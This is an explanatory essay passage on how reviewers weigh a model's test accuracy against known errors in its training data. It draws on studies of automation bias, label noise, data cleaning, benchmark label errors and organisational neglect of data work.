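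The labels did not affect recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues take the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating, which is 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

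| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| First experiment: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Second experiment: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Second experiment: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the physicians treated patients with the favourable label much more often and thought the drug worked better for those patients. In the first experiment, physicians' general attitudes to AI and their ratings of this system's reliability did not significantly affect how often they gave the drug, so it wasn't only AI enthusiasts who deferred to the system.

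The physicians' choices made the AI's mistake harder to see. A physician who treated patients at the average rates in the first experiment would have given the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. Around 19 patients would then have recovered in the first group and 14 in the second. Anyone who only counted recoveries would have thought the label was right, but more patients recovered in the first group because more of them got the drug. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare only the treated patients, 70% of whom recovered in each group.

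Even that comparison would not have settled the matter. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the margin of error on the difference between their recovery rates is about

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 27 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 17) ≈ 0.28

or 28 percentage points either way. The outcomes were therefore compatible with a fairly large difference in sensitivity. Physicians who assumed that somebody had validated the AI, as Vinas and colleagues think they probably did, could reasonably have gone on believing that there was some difference.

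The physicians' ratings in the second experiment are harder to defend in this way. At the average rates, a physician would have treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, enough to rule out a benefit of more than about 24 points. Yet physicians gave the useless drug ratings of 67.6 and 47.2. They seriously misread the evidence, but the AI may have had little to do with it. People often overestimate a treatment when they use it a lot and many patients recover anyway, an error that psychologists call a causal illusion. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were also close to 70 in both experiments, so some physicians may have reported how many treated patients recovered, without comparing them with the untreated.

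It is also unclear whether the label had to come from a machine. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025) ran an earlier version of the task with members of the public and did not attribute the classification to AI (*The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*). Participants with a large budget for the drug gave it to both groups at similar rates but still judged it more effective for patients with the favourable label, so unequal treatment cannot be the whole explanation. The original instructions seem to have influenced their judgement directly. The 2026 experiments had no group that saw the same labels without the mention of AI, so it is unknown whether mentioning AI made physicians more deferential, less deferential or neither.

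Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference. Doctors learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing else about the disease. Their task also differed from a reviewer's. They never saw an accuracy figure or learned of any fault in the AI's data, so they had to infer from patients' outcomes that the labels were wrong. A reviewer may already know the labels are wrong but have no outcomes to check.

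### Weaker effects among cadets and experts

Kahn and colleagues found much less deference among people with relevant training. They compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

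Kahn and colleagues analyzed errors in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. They counted a switch to a wrong recommendation as automation bias and a failure to follow a correct one as algorithm aversion. Cadets showed automation bias in 3.9% of these rounds and algorithm aversion in 44.4%, while the public showed automation bias in 9.0% and algorithm aversion in 45.1%. On these figures, people seem far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

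However, the percentages are shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was correct and nobody could follow wrong advice. Each person had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so the public sample should have produced about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 such rounds, close to the 1,592 that the researchers used as their total. Looking only at rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate the rate of automation bias at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Even these figures may understate how often people gave up a correct answer, because anyone who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no correct answer to give up.

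The figures for algorithm aversion are more seriously flawed. The researchers counted 718 cases of it among the public, but the AI's advice can have been right in only about 800 rounds. If the count were accurate, people would have rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count more likely includes everyone who kept their original answer, even if that answer was right and the AI agreed with it. The study therefore cannot show that aversion was more common than automation bias, although the difference in automation bias between cadets and the public still stands.

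Better judgement about AI may not fully explain that difference. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, which is close to chance. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. But practice scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, so the public's difficulty with the task may not explain much of the gap. The surveys also took place three years apart, in 2022 and 2025.

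The comparison with human advice challenges the automation bias view more strongly. Neither the cadets nor the public changed their answers significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that it was still in training, while the public responded about equally to both. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, and a reviewer who trusts a model because of its test score may be reasoning in much the same way as the cadets.

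Other studies also suggest that people defer less when they know the task. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had paid online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in three studies where experts did a task from their own work, and the four studies that found no automation bias also had experts do such tasks.

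This is a count of studies, and the survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten. The count does not combine their error rates, and a study may fail to find automation bias because it had too few participants. Ziadeh and Knoche also describe automation bias as always trusting the AI over one's own judgement, a much stricter criterion than Kahn and colleagues' single switch. The count also cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effects of motivation or difficulty. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging a present case.

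Still, the pattern might explain why the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study did so poorly, since their expertise was no use with an invented disease. Many people who approve models could be in a similar position. A hospital manager may know a great deal about medicine but have no practice in judging how wrong labels affect a diagnostic model.

### Whether the label fits

A participant in the aircraft task could see from the wings and tail that the AI was wrong. Learning that 6% of a model's training labels are wrong is not comparable evidence that its 94% accuracy figure is wrong. If somebody checked the test labels independently, the model did get 94% of the test cases right, however bad its training data were. A reviewer who still prefers the model has therefore not necessarily discounted evidence against it.

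The term "automation bias" fits better when the reviewer has reason to suspect that the test labels came from the same faulty process but never asks. The reviewer would then be relying on a reassuring test score instead of making an obvious check, which is the kind of lapse in vigilance that human factors researchers describe. Even then, the reviewer may not have asked because nobody in the organisation could have answered. Researchers also sometimes use the term very broadly. Chen and Sundar, for example, applied it to trust that came from good training data.

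To call the preference a bias, researchers would need to know how much the score ought to count. Suppose model A was trained on faulty labels and scores higher than model B. Then

odds that A is better, given its higher score = odds beforehand × (chance that A scores higher if it is better) / (chance that A scores higher if it is worse)

A reviewer with no initial opinion puts the odds that A is the better model at 1 to 1. On a clean test, A might have a 95% chance of scoring higher if it is better and a 5% chance if it is worse. If A does score higher, the odds become 19 to 1, and the reviewer should be 95% confident that A is better. A's faulty training labels might lower the starting odds a little, but a strong test result would outweigh that.

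If the test labels contain the same errors as A's training labels, A could gain points by repeating them. It might then have a 90% chance of scoring higher if it is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. The odds fall to 1.5 to 1, and the reviewer should be only 60% confident that A is better. The numbers are invented to illustrate why the same preference can be sound in one case and poorly supported in the other.

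Researchers could ask reviewers to estimate these chances, and then have them bet on which model will do better on independently checked cases. Some reviewers may say that errors in the test make no difference. They have misunderstood how testing works, and a better explanation might change their minds. Others may give estimates that imply 60% confidence and then bet as if they were 95% sure. That would be much stronger evidence of bias, because they would be ignoring their own estimates.

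The preference would be evidence of automation bias specifically only if people made the mistake more often with machines than with other equally accurate sources, such as the human inspectors in the earlier experiment. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) made this kind of comparison in medicine in *AI adoption by human experts*. They had 372 Danish primary care physicians make decisions about possible urinary tract infections before and after receiving a diagnostic signal, to compare how much weight physicians give to AI and to established tools of equal accuracy. For model reviewers, the machine and the inspectors would need to have the same score on a test with the same known flaw.

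## The view that the more accurate model is often the right choice

A reviewer who keeps the higher-scoring model after learning about its bad training labels may be judging it by its results. Those results depend on the number of examples and the learning method, among other things, as well as on the labels. A model trained on 100,000 records with some errors may do better than one trained on 5,000 perfect records, and a reviewer could not tell this from a list of the errors.

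The research behind this view tested models. It did not study how people choose between them after hearing about bad data, so it is evidence only about whether choosing the more accurate model would be right. For the view to hold, models must often perform well despite errors in their training data, and testing must reveal when they don't. There is good evidence for the first condition. The second depends mostly on where the test labels came from.

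### How a model can learn the right answers from wrong labels

Random errors do limited harm when a model is trained on many similar cases, because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with eight points in two classes, where each label has a 25% chance of being wrong. If a model is trained on one label per point and fits them all, it fits the wrong labels too, so it gets 75% of the points right. With 32 labels, about four per point, the model that fits the labels best gets every point right, even though its predictions don't match a quarter of the labels it was trained on.

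Real models can behave either way, depending on their training. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, trained neural networks to read handwritten digits after randomly corrupting some of the labels. With a standard training method, networks trained for the full planned time got only 34% of correctly labelled test digits right, because they went on to memorise the errors. Networks whose training ended when their accuracy on held-out digits stopped improving got 88% right.

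This result supports the view quite strongly. Both sets of networks learned from equally bad data, so a reviewer with only a list of the errors in that data could not have told them apart. Held-out accuracy did distinguish them, even though the held-out labels contained the same kind of random error.

Errors in a model's inputs are often easier to tolerate than wrong labels. *From Garbage to Gold* (Lee-St. John, Lawson and Piechowski-Jozwiak, 2026) offers a theory of why. Suppose a hospital wants to predict strokes, which depend on a state of health that nobody can measure directly. Each entry in a patient's record is an imperfect sign of that state. Somebody may have recorded it wrongly, and even a correct blood pressure reading reveals only part of the patient's health. Cleaning the data fixes the recording mistakes but cannot make blood pressure a better sign of health, whereas adding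 more signs helps with both problems.

In a hypothetical example, one perfectly clean sign matches the patient's underlying health 90% of the time, and further cleaning cannot improve on that. If the hospital instead has 25 signs that each match 70% of the time and err independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

Lee-St. John and colleagues prove their results for yes-or-no variables under idealised conditions. They developed the theory to explain an earlier project at Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, in which a model used several thousand uncleaned variables to predict first strokes and heart attacks among 588,105 patients. The model performed better than they would have expected the traditional risk model to perform. That comparison does not show how much better the same model would have been with cleaned records.

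Systematic errors in the labels are still a problem under this theory. If a hospital's coding habits distort both its patient histories and its recorded diagnoses, adding variables only helps the model learn those habits. Lee-St. John and colleagues write that the robustness they describe then "fails spectacularly". They recommend focusing on the labels, even if the inputs have to stay dirty.

### Why cleaning often makes little difference

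In *CleanML*, an early large comparison of data-cleaning methods, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) found that cleaning often failed to improve models. The researchers applied automatic cleaning tools to 14 real datasets and trained seven kinds of model. To measure the effect of cleaning the training data, they trained each model on the original data and again on the cleaned data, then tested both versions on the same cleaned test set. To measure the effect of cleaning the test data, they tested the same model on the original and cleaned test sets. They repeated each comparison on 20 random splits of the data and counted only statistically significant differences.

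| What the researchers cleaned | Performance rose | No significant change | Performance fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in training data | 19% | 59% | 22% |
| Wrong labels in test data | 75% | 18% | 8% |
| Missing values | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Outliers | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Duplicates | 11% | 67% | 22% |
| Inconsistent entries | 12% | 88% | 0% |

The last three rows combine experiments on training and test data. For missing values, the researchers compared two methods, filling the gaps and deleting the incomplete training records.

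Cleaning the training labels lowered performance slightly more often than it raised it. Cleaning the test labels usually raised the score, but this is partly circular. The tool flags labels that contradict a model's confident predictions, so changing them makes the labels match models' predictions more often.

The table is also better evidence about automatic cleaning than about the value of correct data. In four of the five datasets with wrong labels, Li and colleagues had added the errors themselves. The fifth, a clothing dataset, had real errors, and there the tool lowered performance in 9 of 14 experiments. Correcting the labels by hand gave better results than using the tool. So a reviewer who hears that cleaning didn't help should ask whether it removed the errors. The same doubt applies to the Google Play study, which also relied on automatic detectors.

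More recent work suggests that it is hard to predict which cleaning method will produce the best model. Nevin et al. (2025), in *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines*, trained over 6,000 models to predict the ages of people in a US census or the prices of Airbnb listings. For the Airbnb data, they tried 98 combinations of ways to handle missing values, outliers and duplicates. They cleaned the training and test data separately, so they could pair any version of one with any version of the other.

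Random forests, one of the three kinds of model, did best with training data cleaned the same way as the test data for only 5 of the 98 versions of the Airbnb test data. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the matching version would come first by luck only about once in 98 tries. Nevin et al. also chose each winner and tested its advantage on the same 20 splits of the data, which tends to exaggerate the advantage. Still, their results give a reviewer little reason to think they could pick the best model from how its training data was cleaned.

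The study also found that the choice of cleaning method for the test data could change scores much more than the choice for the training data. In one comparison, random forests always beat gradient boosting when both were tested on the same version of the data. But gradient boosting scored higher on some versions where the researchers had deleted incomplete records than random forests did on versions where they had filled in the gaps. Anyone who compared those two scores would have picked the wrong model. Cleaning can change the prices that a model has to predict, so a higher score may only mean that the test became easier. Nevin et al. used only two datasets, and neither came with a version known to be correct.

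Cleaning data helps more clearly when a wrong value can't be outweighed by correct values for the same item. Manoj and colleagues trained a model to predict a property of materials and measured its errors against the true values. When 15% of the training values were wrong, its average error rose by 32%. Taking the median of the reported values for each material hardly helped, because most materials had only one report. A combination of cleaning steps, including correcting values that were off by powers of ten, brought the average error to within about 3% of its level with perfect data.

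Errors in training data can therefore do anywhere from almost no harm to a great deal, and the number of errors is a poor guide to how much. This is a good reason to rely on a test, provided the test is sound.

### When the better model still scores higher

The test can be sound enough for choosing between models even if some of its labels are wrong. Suppose that a task has two possible answers, that a share e of the test labels is wrong, and that the errors are random. A model with true accuracy a then scores a point in two situations, when it and the label are both right and when they are both wrong. So

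measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If 10% of the labels are wrong, two models with true accuracies of 90% and 85% score 82% and 78% against those labels. The better model still scores higher whenever the fraction of wrong labels, e, is less than half, because the gap between the scores is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e, which is then positive.

The lead does shrink, from five points to four in this example, so chance has more influence on the result. To distinguish the models as reliably as with perfect labels, the test needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many cases, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. That is about 1.6 times as many if 10% of the labels are wrong and 6.25 times as many if 30% are.

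The formula also implies that, with random errors, even a perfect model has an expected score of only 1 − e, or 90% here. A model that scores clearly higher has probably learned some of the errors, which means they aren't random.

Toner and Storkey give a version of the formula for any number of classes. They also prove that the most accurate model is guaranteed to rank first among any set of competing models only when every wrong label is equally likely, regardless of the case and its true class.

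Chen and colleagues prove a weaker result for errors that depend on the true class, as when clerks confuse letters with memos more often than with invoices. If the correct label is still the most common one within each class, a perfect model has the highest expected score. But reviewers choose between imperfect models, and the less accurate of these can have the higher expected score.

Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease, and its records miss the disease in 30% of them but never record it falsely. One model correctly identifies 95% of the sick patients and 80% of the healthy ones, for a true accuracy of 87.5%. Another identifies 75% of the sick and 95% of the healthy, for 85%. Measured against the clinic's records, the first model scores 74% and the second 77.5%. The second scores higher because it misses more sick patients, and a miss is scored as correct when the records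 also missed the disease.

In practice, scores based on faulty labels often work better than these proofs guarantee. Toner and Storkey tested six training methods on ten corrupted datasets, some with random errors and some with patterned ones. They chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on held-out labels that were either faulty or clean. In 93% of the combinations, stopping based on faulty labels produced a model about as good as stopping based on clean ones.

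That is encouraging, but they were choosing between stages of the same network, which probably have more in common than two rival models do. They also found a clear failure with decision trees, which classify cases through a series of simple questions. After they switched 42% of the labels to one particular wrong class, the tree that scored best on the faulty labels had a true accuracy 18% below that of the best tree.

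### When a model gains points by repeating errors

Ranking models by test accuracy can be much more misleading if the training and test labels share a systematic error. Suppose a fault in an insurer's records reverses the fraud labels for one group of claims, which makes up 10% of both the training and the test data. Model D has learned the fault, so it gives the reversed label for 95% of that group, but it correctly classifies 90% of the other claims. Model C correctly classifies 88% of claims in every group.

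| | Model D | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 95% = 90.5% | 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 12% = 80.4% |
| True accuracy | 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 5% = 81.5% | 88% |

D leads by about ten points on the test but is actually 6.5 points worse. As in the earlier example with random errors, 10% of the labels are wrong, so a reviewer can't tell from the error rate alone whether to trust the score. With these figures, D would still be the worse model if the fault affected a much smaller group, as long as that group made up more than about 2.4% of claims.

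If the errors in the test labels were random, even a perfect model would be expected to score only 90%, but D scores 90.5%. A reviewer who knew roughly how many test labels were wrong would therefore have reason to be suspicious. This check won't always work, because a model can repeat many errors and still score below 90%.

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) found the same warning sign in a widely used test for sorting scanned documents. The test contains 400,000 pages, most of them released through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Seven annotators spent about two years checking every label and found roughly 10.5% of them wrong. A model that sorted the pages correctly should therefore score only about 90%, yet the best published result is 98.8%. Larson and Leach conclude that a model with this score must reproduce most of the wrong labels.

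The errors are systematic enough for a model to learn. When the annotators found a better category for a page labelled as a letter, that category was memo 84% of the time. The models could also use the identification codes that the parties to the lawsuits had stamped on the pages. Documents of the same type tend to have neighbouring numbers, so a program given only the codes can assign 69% of pages to their recorded category. Models trained on the original labels relied on the codes mostly for pages with wrong labels. When Larson and Leach trained models on corrected labels, erasing the codes lowered their scores by at most 1.5 points.

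Successive versions of one leading family of models differ by less than a point on this test, far too little to show which is better. The 10.5% figure is open to some dispute because the collection came without category definitions, so Larson and Leach had to write their own. About half of the pages they counted as errors fit none of the 16 categories, so no model could have classified them correctly. But a score of 98.8% would be believable only if different definitions removed nearly all of the errors.

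Wrong test labels don't always put the wrong model first. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets and had crowd workers check them. One was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Removing its confirmed errors left the ranking of 34 image classifiers largely unchanged.

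The models ranked very differently on just the photographs that had a wrong label and a clear correct one. NASNet, a large model, matched the wrong labels most often but fell to 29th place when the researchers scored the models against the correct labels. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last place to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning the patterns in wrong labels.

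To imitate noisier data, they then removed correctly labelled photographs at random. Once the share of originally mislabelled photographs in the test rose from 2.9% to 9%, ResNet-18 was more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. Larger models still scored higher on the original labels. This suggests that a reviewer with moderately noisy data could easily choose the wrong model.

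The way the researchers found the errors probably exaggerates NASNet's fall. They used ResNet-50 to flag suspicious ImageNet labels, so the confirmed errors are mostly photographs for which ResNet-50 had predicted the correct label, and similar models would tend to predict it too. But this doesn't explain why ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50, and Northcutt and colleagues found the same advantage for smaller models on another set of images.

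Rankings can stay nearly the same even when error rates are very high. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?*, 32% of the ImageNet photographs in ImageNet-Hard have no correct label, yet correcting the labels moved the ten best models by at most two places. ImageNet-Hard was built from photographs that models got wrong, however, so it may leave out many of the label errors that models learn easily.

The same kind of selection also concentrates wrong labels. Of the ImageNet photographs on which 66 classifiers were all marked wrong, 61% had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of the whole collection. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that tests derived from ImageNet have error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as ImageNet's own. A low score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model is bad.

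Wrong labels can hide how good a model is, as they do with model C. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a test in which models decide which meaning a word has in a sentence. When people corrected the labels of 211 test items, the language model GPT-5.5 gained 190 points and lost 5, which means it had already answered most of those items correctly.

### Correct labels on misleading cases

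A high score can also mislead when every label is right. In *Data Leakage in Applied ML*, Malik reproduced a published study that used chest X-rays to distinguish COVID-19 from pneumonia and from healthy lungs. The model got 92% of the test images right, but the healthy and pneumonia images came from children and the COVID-19 images from adults, so the model could recognise COVID-19 by the size of the patient. When Malik repeated the work using only adult X-rays, accuracy fell to 51%.

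Age alone cannot explain the 92% accuracy. If the three groups were equally large, a model that could only tell adults from children would get all the COVID-19 images and half of the rest right, or about 67%. The original model must also have used some difference between healthy children and those with pneumonia, though not necessarily a medical one. The second experiment used different collections of images, so part of the drop in accuracy may have had other causes, such as harder cases.

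The problem here was visible in the description of where the images came from. An audit of the labels would have found nothing wrong, and an ordinary held-out test had the same flaw as the training data. So evidence about the data can be more useful than a good test score, even when the labels are correct.

Repeated cases can also inflate a score. In the tobacco documents, about 35% of the test pages have a copy or near-copy in the training data, often the same form with different details filled in. A model can classify those pages by matching them to the training copies, which won't work for a form that isn't in the training data.

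### When accuracy should outweigh evidence about the data

A good score should outweigh known errors in the training data if the test meets four conditions:

- Someone established the test labels separately from the training labels.
- The test cases resemble the ones the model will face in use.
- The test contains no copies of training cases.
- Both models answered the same cases, and enough of them to rule out luck.

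Any harm from the training errors will then already have lowered the score, so a reviewer who also marked the model down for its bad data would be counting that harm twice.

Many reviewers won't have an independent clean test set, because building one takes extra work. They can still trust the order of the scores if the errors in the test labels are random and affect well under half of the cases. But they need some evidence that the errors are random, such as checking a sample of labels and finding that mistakes aren't concentrated in any group or class. If a model scores above the ceiling that random errors would set, that is evidence that the errors aren't random.

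If nobody knows whether the errors follow a pattern, a large enough lead may still show which model is more accurate. At worst, a wrong label marks one model's wrong answer as right and the other's right answer as wrong. So if a share q of the test labels is wrong, the measured lead differs from the true lead by at most 2q. Apart from the usual sampling error, a model that leads by more than 2q is more accurate whatever the pattern of errors.

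With 5% of the labels wrong, a model would need to lead by more than ten points. Model D leads by about ten points but would need 20. The insurer choosing between models with accuracies of 94% and 91% would need a lead of 12 points if 6% of its test labels were wrong, and it has only three. Competing models seldom differ by so much, so a reviewer who applies this rule will more often have reason to check the test labels than to accept the winner.

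Accuracy also has to be the right thing to measure. The clinic's second model would be a poor choice for screening even if it were slightly more accurate than the first, because it misses a quarter of the sick patients. Similarly, training data errors that mostly affect a small group may matter even when overall accuracy is high, because the group has little influence on the overall score.

If the higher-scoring model's lead fails these checks, either model could still be the better one, and a reviewer should then consider what they know about the training data. A reviewer who learned that D was trained on the reversed labels and C on correct ones would have good reason to choose C despite its lower score.

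## The view that data work is undervalued and unseen

A reviewer may understand that bad labels can make a test unreliable and still approve the higher-scoring model, because nobody in the organisation has the time, budget or responsibility to check whether that has happened. On this view, reviewers prefer the higher-scoring model mostly because of how organisations divide up and reward work.

Once a model exists, measuring its held-out accuracy takes little work, and managers can easily compare the result with last year's figure. Checking data produces no such number. A team that spends a month checking labels and finds them sound has little to show for it. If the team finds a problem, the launch slips, and correcting the test may lower the score. Either way, the person who raised the question has made trouble for colleagues, and the customers who benefit will probably never know.

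### Data cascades

The best-known evidence for this view is a set of interviews by researchers at Google. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) talked to 53 people who were building AI for uses such as cancer diagnosis, lending and landslide detection. Twenty-three worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The paper's title, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, quotes one of them.

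The researchers use the term "data cascade" for harm that builds up later in a project because an earlier data problem was neglected. In their interviews, 92% of participants described at least one cascade, and 45.3% described two or more. Some cascades took two or three years to appear. The researchers identified four causes, and a participant could report more than one.

| Cause | Participants | Example |
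|---|---|---|
| The real world differed from the training data or changed | 54.7% | Weather moved a traffic camera slightly, and the model stopped detecting violations |
| Developers knew too little about the subject | 43.4% | A model learned from insurers' past decisions on claims, 10–15% of which were wrong |
| The people collecting data had other priorities | 32.1% | Field workers forgot to reset an app, which recorded locations every hour instead of every five minutes |
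| Organisations documented data poorly | 20.8% | Partners changed a data format, and a medical robotics team lost four months of data |

One cascade began with records of poaching in India. A team used them to build and deploy a model that predicted where poachers would strike next. Patrollers then told the team that the predicted locations were wrong. The developers worked through the problem with them and learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. The patrols were already overstretched, so sending them to the wrong places risked leaving other areas open to poachers. The participant who described this danger did not report how many animals died because of it.

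A held-out test would not have revealed the problem, because attacks missing from the records would be missing from the test too. Sambasivan and colleagues note that a model could fit such records perfectly and still fail outside the narrow range of events the records cover. The patrollers could have warned the team much earlier, but developers in the study mostly brought in such experts to collect data or to help after something had gone wrong.

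The 92% figure is a share of the people interviewed, not the share of AI projects that bad data harmed. It relies on their own accounts of what went wrong, and the researchers found many of them through professional networks. Interviews about data problems also tend to bring out the projects where data caused trouble, and nobody counted the projects in which faulty data did no harm.

Insisting on clean data would not have prevented many of these cascades either, because in the most common kind, developers had often trained on data that were too clean. Eye disease models trained on spotless images failed in use when images had specks of dust on them. A few teams deliberately added flaws to their training data to avoid this.

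The interviews support the organisational view more directly where participants described their incentives. Building models led to publications and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and brought little reward. Clients expected high performance but were reluctant to pay for good data, so some developers tuned models to look impressive in demonstrations. People under that pressure would have an obvious reason to prefer the higher-scoring model. But the researchers did not ask anyone to choose between two models, and they did not compare well-rewarded data teams with badly rewarded ones.

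### Who answers for the data

More recent interviews suggest that the problem persists in organisations that take data seriously. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners from nine organisations, conducted between April and June 2026. Nine of the 16 worked on cars and other safety-critical systems. Each team tended to own one data source, one model or one set of checks, and could explain that part. No role covered the whole chain from the original data to the model's decisions, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

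Suppose a reviewer asks whether the errors in a model's training labels also affected its test labels. The labelling team knows how it labelled the records, the modelling team knows how it split them, and a third team knows which automatic checks the records passed. The reviewer needs all three answers, but no one is responsible for collecting them.

There is also too much data to check by hand. An engineer working on automated driving gave the example of a misplaced lane marking in a laser scan of a road, an error that the automatic checks could not catch. The team trained a model and re-examined the scans on which its answers differed most from the labels, although such a model can share the labels' mistakes.

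Sometimes the most important records don't exist. Another participant's team could study 10,000 car crashes, but the worst crashes destroyed their recording equipment. The participant estimated that the missing tenth of crashes accounted for 95% of fatal accidents. Even careful, well-paid workers could not have recovered the missing records by checking the available ones.

Gopinath and colleagues conclude that data problems spread even in mature organisations, so neglect may not fully explain them. More money would buy more checking, but someone would still have to be responsible for connecting the results. The sample is small and draws heavily on the car industry, and the researchers present the links between fragmented ownership and lower trust as their interpretation, not as proven causes.

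Interviews at Google also suggest that people who value data quality may still check little of their data. All ten practitioners in *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (Qian, Reif and Kahng, 2024) considered data quality a major challenge, and it was their top priority. Yet they all looked at data in spreadsheets, often only a handful of examples. One would read the first ten and perhaps some from the middle. They also disagreed about what counted as good data, so a manager who wanted to reward quality would have had trouble measuring it.

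Model developers told Qian and colleagues that they looked at the training data only when a model's results surprised them. One said that otherwise they assumed the data team had fixed everything. This habit catches errors that make a model perform noticeably worse, but it would miss the reversed fraud labels that model D learned in the earlier example, because those errors raised its score and gave nobody a reason to look.

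Automation may have widened the gap between the effort of building a model and the effort of checking its data. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021), in *Fits and Starts*, interviewed 29 analysts and managers about AutoML, software that automates steps such as choosing and tuning models. Preparing the data still took a lot of human labour. One participant called model building fast and easy, but said their team spent 40–50% of its time bringing data together.

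Participants also worried that people could now build models without understanding the data or the methods, and one thought this gap in knowledge was growing. Such a person can read an accuracy score but may not know what to ask about the labels behind it. AutoML also helped some participants, who used quick trial models to find problems in their data early. However, only eight of the 29 participants were active AutoML users, and the tools have changed a great deal since 2021.

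### Where the 80% figure comes from

The 80% estimate mentioned earlier often appears as the claim that data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data. *Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data* (2020) traces one chain of citations from an IBM product page to a *Harvard Business Review* blog post, then an IBM blog, and finally a 2016 survey by CrowdFlower, a company that sold data cleaning and labelling.

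In CrowdFlower's *2016 Data Scientist report* (2016), a survey of only about 80 people, 60% of respondents spent more time cleaning and organising data than on anything else, and 19% spent the most time collecting it. Ramel (2016), in *Data Scientists Love Jobs, Dislike What They Do Most*, reported these figures correctly as shares of respondents. But *Forbes*, as quoted by Guess in *Survey Shows Data Scientists Spend Most of Their Time Cleaning Data*, treated them as shares of working time and added them to get around 80%. The survey did not find that data scientists spend 80% of their time on cleaning, since someone who spent 30% of the week cleaning, and less on every other task, would be counted in the 60%.

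This mistake seemed to give the figure some evidence, but the figure is older. CrowdFlower also credited an estimate of "up to 80%" to the *New York Times*, which in 2014 had given a range of 50–80% based on interviews and expert estimates. That range included collecting data. *Tidy Data*, a paper on organising datasets, says that 80% is often quoted and cites a 2003 work by Dasu and Johnson. A European Union report later repeated it as a rule of thumb, and Bruno (2020), in *Cost of Data Wrangling*, noted that the report did not make the number's source clear.

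Surveys that asked about shares of time have produced much lower figures. In a 2018 survey by Kaggle, which runs machine learning competitions, respondents put cleaning at 15% of a typical project and gathering data at about 11%. A survey by the software company Anaconda, described in *Data Prep Still Dominates Data Scientists' Time, Survey Finds*, found that preparation took about 45% of data scientists' time, and that cleaning made up more than half of that preparation. Anaconda's *2022 State of Data Science*, a survey of 3,493 people, put preparation and cleaning together at 37.75% of their time. Analysts in a survey reported by ITPro spent 10.57 hours a week collecting and preparing data and 11.23 hours analysing it.

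These surveys categorised tasks differently, and people are not very good at estimating how they spend their time. Still, a figure between a quarter and a half seems far more likely than 80%. That is a large part of the working week, so organisations do pay for a lot of data work. But most of that work may be joining tables and fixing formats, and a team could spend two days a week on data preparation without ever checking whether its test labels are right.

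### Costs outside the timesheet

The hours that data work takes are its most visible burden. The tobacco document collection that Larson and Leach corrected has 400,000 pages. Reading it once at 20 seconds a page would take one person about 2,200 hours, more than a year's work, not counting time to discuss difficult cases.

Waiting for data also costs developers money, because their product earns nothing in the meantime. Participants told Sambasivan and colleagues that deadlines and thin margins often stopped them from improving data. They also said that teams that discovered a problem only after building the model sometimes had to collect data again or abandon the project.

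Many checks also need experts, who have other work to do. One participant in India said that a clinician entering data is not attending to the patient. Another said that doctors were unwilling to run a test for as long as the developers needed, so 25–30% of the recordings were under ten minutes and useless for analysis. Projects often added such tasks to the jobs of nurses, farmers and patrollers without paying them properly for the extra work.

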